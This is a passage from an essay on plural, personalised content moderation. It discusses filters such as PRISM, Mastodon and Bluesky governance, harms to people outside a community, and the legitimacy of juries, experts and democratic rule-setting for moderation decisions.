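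In a test on 1,702 past judgments by 100 people, PRISM had a macro-F1 of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 61.8 for one filter applied to everyone and 74.5 for a personalised filter without the separate experts. PRISM caught 750 of the 752 posts that the person judging them had called hateful, but it also hid 311 of the other 950, nearly a third.

These results may be too favourable. Each person had made only 10 to 25 judgments and the test used about 17 per person, so the researchers probably tested many of the profiles on the same judgments used to build them. In a separate test on judgments that had been held back, the personalised filters still beat the universal one after only two ratings. This fits the evidence from *PLURIHARMS* that people's own earlier ratings predict their later ones well.

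### Local rules on Mastodon and labels on Bluesky

Mastodon already lets communities set their own rules on a large scale. It is a network of thousands of independently run servers whose users can follow each other. Each server's administrators write its rules and can cut its connection to another server ("defederate").

In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers in August 2024. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main subjects on both small and large servers, and together made up about 40 percent of the rule topics. A server with ten times as many users had about 34 percent more rules. Larger servers' rules also covered a wider range of subjects, but were harder to read.

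The similarity between servers' rules suggests that communities can agree on some basic limits without a company imposing them. But Muralidharan and colleagues note that servers accept a few basic norms, such as a ban on hate speech, as a condition of connecting, so they are not entirely free to differ. The sample also left out servers with no listed rules. Even servers whose rules cover similar topics may moderate differently, since two that ban hate speech can disagree about whether a reclaimed slur counts.

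Bluesky separates labelling a post from deciding what to do about it. The company runs its own moderation service, which attaches public labels such as "rude" or "graphic-media", and other organisations can run labelling services too. Users choose which of these other services to subscribe to and whether a label should hide a post, add a warning or do nothing. Two people can therefore follow the same accounts but see different posts. For example, a service run by members of a stigmatised group could label hostile uses of a slur but not friendly ones.

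This works only if the services find the posts they are meant to label. Majumdar and colleagues selected 1,000 posts that closely resembled labelled ones but had no label from Bluesky's own service, and human annotators judged 35 percent of them unsafe. Their study did not evaluate outside services, which may do better on subjects they know well but probably have fewer resources. Users are also limited to the categories each service offers. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh object that people on networks like Bluesky and Mastodon still pick from presets somebody else has defined.

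### When harm reaches outsiders

A more ambitious proposal extends the approach of Mastodon, Bluesky and personal filters by giving everyone their own rules. This works well for someone who wants to avoid pictures of food, because hiding the pictures solves the whole problem, but it fails when a post harms people through what others do after reading it.

Suppose a server lets its members publish private addresses (doxxing). The members have accepted this rule, but a woman whose address they publish may not belong to the server. Hiding the post from her feed doesn't protect her, because the danger comes from the people who can still see it. If 95 percent of 20,000 readers filter out such posts, the other 1,000 can still see her address, and they may include the people most likely to turn up at her door.

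Threats and incitement are similar. A filter that hides a credible threat from its target could leave her less safe, since she might have called the police if she had seen it. Incitement to violence may endanger people who never visit the space where it appears. Other servers can defederate from that space, but this only stops their own users from seeing the post.

Defenders of personal rules mostly accept this. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh assume that platforms will still remove clearly illegal content, and say that platforms are widely expected to deal with collective harms such as targeted harassment and coordinated manipulation. Gajewska and colleagues want every platform to enforce basic safety standards and personal filters to handle only cases that depend heavily on context.

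This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that everyone gets their own rules. Communities and users would choose rules only for posts that affect nobody outside the group that accepted those rules. Platforms would then have to judge which posts those are. A forum's running joke about a named teacher may seem to affect only the forum until strangers start phoning the school. Somebody also has to set the outer limits on the rules communities and users can choose, which raises a question of legitimacy.

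### The burden on targets

Personal rules can also shift work from the platform to the people who receive the most abuse. Someone who encounters slurs every day has to find a filter, describe what hurts, correct its mistakes and update it when abusers change their wording, while someone who rarely encounters them can ignore the settings. PRISM relies fully on a user's own profile only after 100 ratings, so a person targeted by abuse might have to read a lot of it to train the system. Gajewska and colleagues acknowledge that this could exhaust marginalised users further.

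They propose that platforms filter severe abuse by default, so that users who want to see it have to opt out. They also propose letting users subscribe to profiles from civil society organisations they trust instead of building their own. Both measures would considerably reduce the work for users, and the early gains from only two ratings suggest that a filter can be useful long before it is fully trained. Several people in the DIY-MOD study also wanted to share filters with relatives, although some worried about what their filters would reveal about them.

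But a shared profile brings back the problem of representation. Chance and colleagues recruited Black and queer raters, who often disagreed about whether a system should report a reclaimed slur. An organisation that maintained one profile for a whole group would have to choose between these views, and members who disagreed with its choice would again have to adjust the settings themselves. Subscribing works best when people can choose among several profiles and see how they differ.

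### People who share one space

Separate rules are hardest to apply when people with different values take part in the same conversation. If the birthday message appears in a shared thread and some readers' filters hide it, those readers will see replies to a missing post. If a filter rewrites it instead, two people may argue about different texts without realising it. DIY-MOD reduces this risk by marking altered posts and letting readers see the original, but other people in the conversation don't see the marks, so they can't tell which version a reader is responding to.

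A personal filter would not satisfy even the four raters who want the post removed, because they object to other members of their group seeing the word without knowing the writer. Each could hide the post from herself and still think the platform should protect the others. So the earlier count, in which personal rules left nobody dissatisfied, is wrong for this post.

Moving to separate spaces also has drawbacks. If group B sets up its own community, its members can ban the word there, but they may lose touch with friends in group A. A small group may not have enough people to keep a separate community going, and someone who belongs to both groups has to follow different rules in each community. Members who disagree with their community's rules are still a minority within it.

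Defenders of filters can answer that a single rule for a shared space also leaves people dissatisfied, and that filters at least let some of them stay. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh's interviewees had been leaving whole communities to avoid posts they found distressing, so without filters, even imperfect ones, such people may not take part in the conversation at all. This is a strong argument for offering filters on top of common rules, but the platform still needs those rules. Filters control only what each person sees, while members of a shared thread also disagree about what others should see, and resolving that disagreement requires a decision that applies to everyone in the thread.

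## Legitimacy when people still disagree

Some people in a shared thread will disagree with whatever a platform decides about a post. In the running example, the platform has to overrule either the six raters who would keep the birthday message or the four who would remove it. A decision is legitimate if even the people it overrules have reason to accept it.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

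The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes between descriptive and normative legitimacy. Surveys can measure descriptive, or perceived, legitimacy, which is how far people accept an authority, but they can't settle whether people have good reason to accept it, which is what normative legitimacy depends on.

A platform can seem legitimate to users without being legitimate, and vice versa. A company could make its removals more popular by falsely claiming that experts had approved them, but users would have no better reason to accept them. Chen and Lee cite research in which representative processes made moderation seem more legitimate. But their simulations showed that a representative panel can still leave some groups less protected, so users could trust a panel that serves them badly.

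Moderation can also improve without users noticing. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, reports on six design workshops held in 2022 with 33 people who work on moderation or study it. One participant, a designer at a game company, said that better detection often does nothing to convince users that decisions have improved.

### Reasonable pluralism

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of normative legitimacy in a divided society in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about how to live, because evidence is complex, concepts are vague and experience affects how each person weighs things. He called this reasonable pluralism and expected it to last as long as people are free. He concluded that the basic terms of political power must be ones that all citizens could reasonably be expected to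 endorse, whatever their religion or philosophy.

Rawls was writing about the constitutions of states, and leaving a country is much harder than deleting an app. But people who leave a large social network may lose touch with friends or customers, so his demand has some force there too. It applies to the rules, not to every result. All ten raters could endorse a rule for deciding about slurs, and some would still dislike its result for the birthday message.

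A standard objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms, keep to those terms if others do, and accept that careful people can disagree. Both camps in the running example count as reasonable, since each accepts the other's point. Someone would not count if he wanted the message removed because he thought the group should not be allowed to post at all. A harder case is a believer who wants the platform to remove mockery of every religion, including those she rejects. She asks for nothing that she would deny to others, but her reasons may mean little to people without a religion. If Rawls's followers call her unreasonable, critics will suspect that "reasonable" just means "liberal", and that reasonable people agree only by definition.

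Defenders can answer that the test concerns how people treat others, not which conclusions they reach, and that someone who fails it loses only a veto over the rules and keeps her right to post and appeal. This makes failing the test less serious, but someone still has to apply it, so a platform should be slow to call its critics unreasonable.

### Experts, juries, contractors and algorithms

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters who makes a moderation decision. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might count as hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence, and used a survey of 56 users to choose nine that divided opinion. Another 93 American Facebook users then saw four of the posts, each with a decision to keep or remove it. The researchers attributed one decision to a paid contractor,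 one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users, but they had assigned the outcomes at random.

After each decision, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5. These covered satisfaction with the decision, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using the process, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The total could range from 5 to 25.

Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to score higher because they are more democratic. The panels also scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms. Their 1.02-point lead over contractors was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences among juries, algorithms, and contractors.

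Agreement with the outcome mattered much more. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement added nearly 1.9 points, so the gap between full disagreement and full agreement was about 7.4. Replacing a jury with an expert panel gained slightly less than moving a user one step towards agreement. Agreement alone explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. (The process does not account for all of the other 73 percent, since some people simply give higher ratings than others.)

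If a process earned acceptance from the people it overruled, ratings of that process should depend less on whether people agreed with the decision. Pan and colleagues found no significant sign of this for any of the four processes, although a sample of 93 could easily miss a modest effect. One of the five ratings was satisfaction with the decision, which is close to agreement and could exaggerate the link, but the researchers got consistent results when they analysed each rating separately.

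The experiment also illustrates the gap between perceived and normative legitimacy, because participants gave experts credit for decisions that no expert had made. Their trust did not simply follow their views on fairness. About half named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, but slightly more participants called it the least trustworthy than called it the most trustworthy. Other research is divided on whether people prefer human moderators to AI, according to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024).

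### Juries of real users

Fan and Zhang proposed digital juries in 2020. Unlike the predicted juries described earlier, these consist of real users who know they are deciding a case. The researchers tested the idea with 82 people in groups of six. Some groups voted without talking, and others chatted for at least four minutes first. Participants saw the juries as more procedurally just than the moderation they were used to, but not as more effective. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) also recounts the finding about procedural justice. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it.

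Pan and colleagues may have found lower ratings for juries in the later experiment because they asked bystanders, whereas Fan and Zhang asked people who had served. Serving on a jury may build trust in it, but on a platform with a billion users, very few people will serve on the jury for any given case.

In a two-week field test, Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization*, gave participants feeds of political Reddit posts moderated either by Reddit's appointed moderators or by a jury of other participants. Liberal and conservative jurors both thought the jury system was fair, though conservative jurors saw it as a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberal jurors did. People who only read the feeds viewed the content similarly under both systems, so the juries had no apparent harm or benefit for them.

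Juries also need to treat similar cases alike. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, brought the same jurors together again under new pseudonyms, so they did not realise they had already deliberated together. The juries were about as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion reinforced the majority's initial view. This result is reassuring about consistency but less so about deliberation, since the minority may have given way without hearing a better argument. A platform could record the original disagreement by asking jurors for private verdicts before they talk.

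The large Chinese platforms Douyin and Weibo already use such juries, in which users vote on moderation cases without seeing each other's votes. *Digital Jurors* (2025) explores whether this model could address problems with companies' top-down moderation, which critics say may be undemocratic and lack legitimacy.

The largest study so far suggests that a jury's design greatly affects how legitimate people think it is. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2023 about who should decide whether content is "harmfully misleading". Respondents were told to suppose that they disagreed with each decision, which is when legitimacy is most in doubt. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

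| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three people, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three people from a representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty people from a representative pool who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.2 |

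Ordinary people can therefore match experts if the jury is large enough and its members are qualified and can talk to each other. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 people added nothing. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts, so people also disagree about who should judge. Respondents rated descriptions rather than real decisions, and the question concerned misleading content, where expertise is clearly relevant. It is less clear that expertise in reclaimed slurs would settle whether the birthday message should stay up.

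### What a procedure can give the losing side

Some participants in Blackwell's workshops thought that users could respect a decision they disagreed with if they respected the process. The experiments suggest that this is harder than it sounds, but a procedure can still give people better reasons to accept a loss if it includes published explanations, appeals, a record of dissent and an expiry date for the rule.

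Suppose the platform sends friendly uses of slurs to a panel and gives the two groups on it equal weight. The writer of the birthday message might then receive this notice:

> We removed your message because it contains a word on our slur list. The panel accepted that you meant it kindly. Six of its ten members would have kept the message because they think a platform should not police how a group uses its own words. Four would have removed it because other members of the group would see the word without knowing you. Our rule gives each group on the panel equal weight. With that weighting, support for removal was 62.5 percent, and we require more than 50 percent. You can appeal by 31 January to people who did not sit on the panel. The rule expires on 30 June 2027 unless the user council renews it.

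The writer learns that nobody thinks she was being hateful, and that she should challenge the equal weighting, not the panel's reading of her message. The six who lost have their view on record and a date when they can try to change the rule. The four who won get a public reason for the removal, which later panels can follow.

The notice also has drawbacks. The writer may be angrier once she knows that most of the panel sided with her. People who know that the panel had eight members from group A and two from group B can work out from the figures that both members of group B voted for removal. A platform could avoid exposing them by using larger panels or by publishing group figures only when combined across many posts.

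The evidence for giving users reasons is encouraging. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research in which users were more likely to see a removal as fair if they knew the guidelines or had received an explanation. The evidence on appeals is more mixed. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which people saw a procedure as fairer when they could state their case, whatever the result. But in a survey experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate* found that a right to contest decisions had little effect by itself. When an algorithm's decision went against users' wishes, they saw it as markedly less legitimate if they could challenge it. Perhaps the offer of an appeal reminded them that the decision could be mistaken.

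Appeals are still worth having because they correct mistakes, whether or not they make users feel better. But an appeal should check the facts, the reasons and whether the panel followed the rule, not just repeat the vote. If a quarter of group A and everyone in group B would remove the message, a new panel of eight people from group A and two from group B would reach the opposite result about 10 percent of the time, whenever nobody chosen from group A favoured removal. Persistent users would therefore win some repeat votes by luck.

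Recorded dissent becomes more useful as it builds up. If most raters opposed 300 of the 400 removals under a rule in its first year, the council would have strong grounds to reconsider it. If the rule has an expiry date, the council has to review that record when the rule expires. Without an expiry date, a side with 40 percent support could lose every case indefinitely while the rule's supporters never had to defend it. But expiry dates create uncertainty, and reopening every rule each year would exhaust everyone except the best-organised campaigners, so expiry dates suit contested rules better than settled ones.

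### The regress of methods

All of this assumes the platform has already chosen the raters, weights, threshold and default. The platform also needs a method for making those choices, and people can dispute that method just as they dispute the post.

Suppose the ten raters vote on whether to weight people equally or groups equally. The four who want the message removed prefer to weight groups equally, and the other six prefer to weight people equally. If this vote is counted with equal weight for each person, weighting people equally wins six to four. If it is counted with equal weight for each group, weighting groups equally wins with 62.5 percent. Each rule wins when it is used to count the vote, so the result depends on which rule was already in force.

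Gamba and colleagues proved for Community Notes that ratings alone cannot show who is neutral, so more data will not provide a neutral starting point. Every constitution has the same problem, because each justification for its starting point needs a further justification, yet people still distinguish better constitutions from worse ones. A platform has to stop at some justification, and it can choose one that it can defend to the losing side and that people can later revise.

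### Three places to stop

Human rights law is one possible source of legitimacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, permits limits on expression only if they are set out in law and necessary for an aim such as protecting other people's rights. It also requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. These standards do not depend on one company's interests, and they give a platform grounds to remove incitement and to resist government pressure to silence critics.

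They help much less with the birthday message, because the raters disagree about whether removal is necessary to protect other readers. The treaty also binds states, so someone has to adapt it for platforms. Pan and colleagues warn that companies may do this work internally, where outsiders cannot see it. In Blackwell's workshops, Susan Benesch, who directs the Dangerous Speech Project, suggested that platforms could take universal definitions from international law and apply them differently in different cultures, but she feared imposing the views of "over-educated cultural elites from a few countries" on everyone else.

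The second candidate is democratic choice by users. The Belfer Center has published a proposal for "platform assemblies" modelled on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Gowder (2023), in *Platform Democracy Now!*, proposes several layers of councils that would write rules and judge cases. People who live under a rule would then have a say in it, which meets Rawls's demand more directly than a company's policy team can.

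But someone still has to decide who belongs to the electorate. A woman whose address a server publishes has a stake in its rules even if she isn't a user. A random draw can also leave out small groups. If a group makes up 2 percent of users, an assembly of 150 will have three of its members on average and none about 5 percent of the time. Reserving seats would solve this, but someone would have to choose which groups get them.

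The third candidate is the owner's discretion. A journalist in the workshops argued that no set of values is shared worldwide, so a platform eventually has to stop trying to please everyone and choose its own. An owner can act quickly, and users know whom to blame. This works well for a small forum whose members can easily find another, but less well for a company with billions of users and a financial interest in the result. A former Facebook product manager told the workshops that anything the company introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement.

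Owners also seem to have the least public support of the three, since the head of the company rated no better than a coin flip in the survey. But that question was about judging posts, and neither it nor the experiment by Pan and colleagues tested who should write the rules. Still, owners' discretion makes it hard for outsiders to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) describes how Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours during an early voting drive in October 2026. Meta blamed a mistake and denied deliberate interference, but critics have little way to check this without independent access to the records.

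Democratic choice within limits set by human rights law seems the easiest approach to defend for contested rules on a large platform. Human rights law protects minorities from some of what a majority might choose, and users decide what it leaves open. Owners would still run the system and handle emergencies. But unless a law requires this arrangement, the owner decides whether to give up power.

### Questions to close

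Some questions should not go to a vote. A researcher in Blackwell's workshops asked whether a platform should listen to a group of users who think child sexual abuse material is "completely okay". She meant that a platform has to take a stand, even if it otherwise tries to follow its users' views of harm.

The harm to children is a better reason for closing this question than the size of the majority. The material records the abuse of children who could not consent, and sharing it harms them again. Nobody who defends sharing it can offer those children terms they could reasonably accept, so the position fails Rawls's test however many people hold it. The platform would therefore apply the ban before any vote, weighting or bridging rule, and would not count a rater's approval of the material as a minority view to represent.

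Settling that question leaves others open. Raters may still disagree about whether the ban covers a parent's photograph of a child in the bath, and a parent whose account the platform suspends by mistake still needs a way to appeal. People who agree completely about the ban can still disagree about whether a company should scan private messages to enforce it, which sets children's safety against everyone's privacy.

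A platform should therefore say exactly which question it is closing and why, because people easily treat too much as settled. Another participant in the workshops, an academic who also moderates, gave a racial epithet as an example of content that everyone agrees should be removed. Yet Chance and colleagues found that even members of the groups such words target disagree about reclaimed uses.
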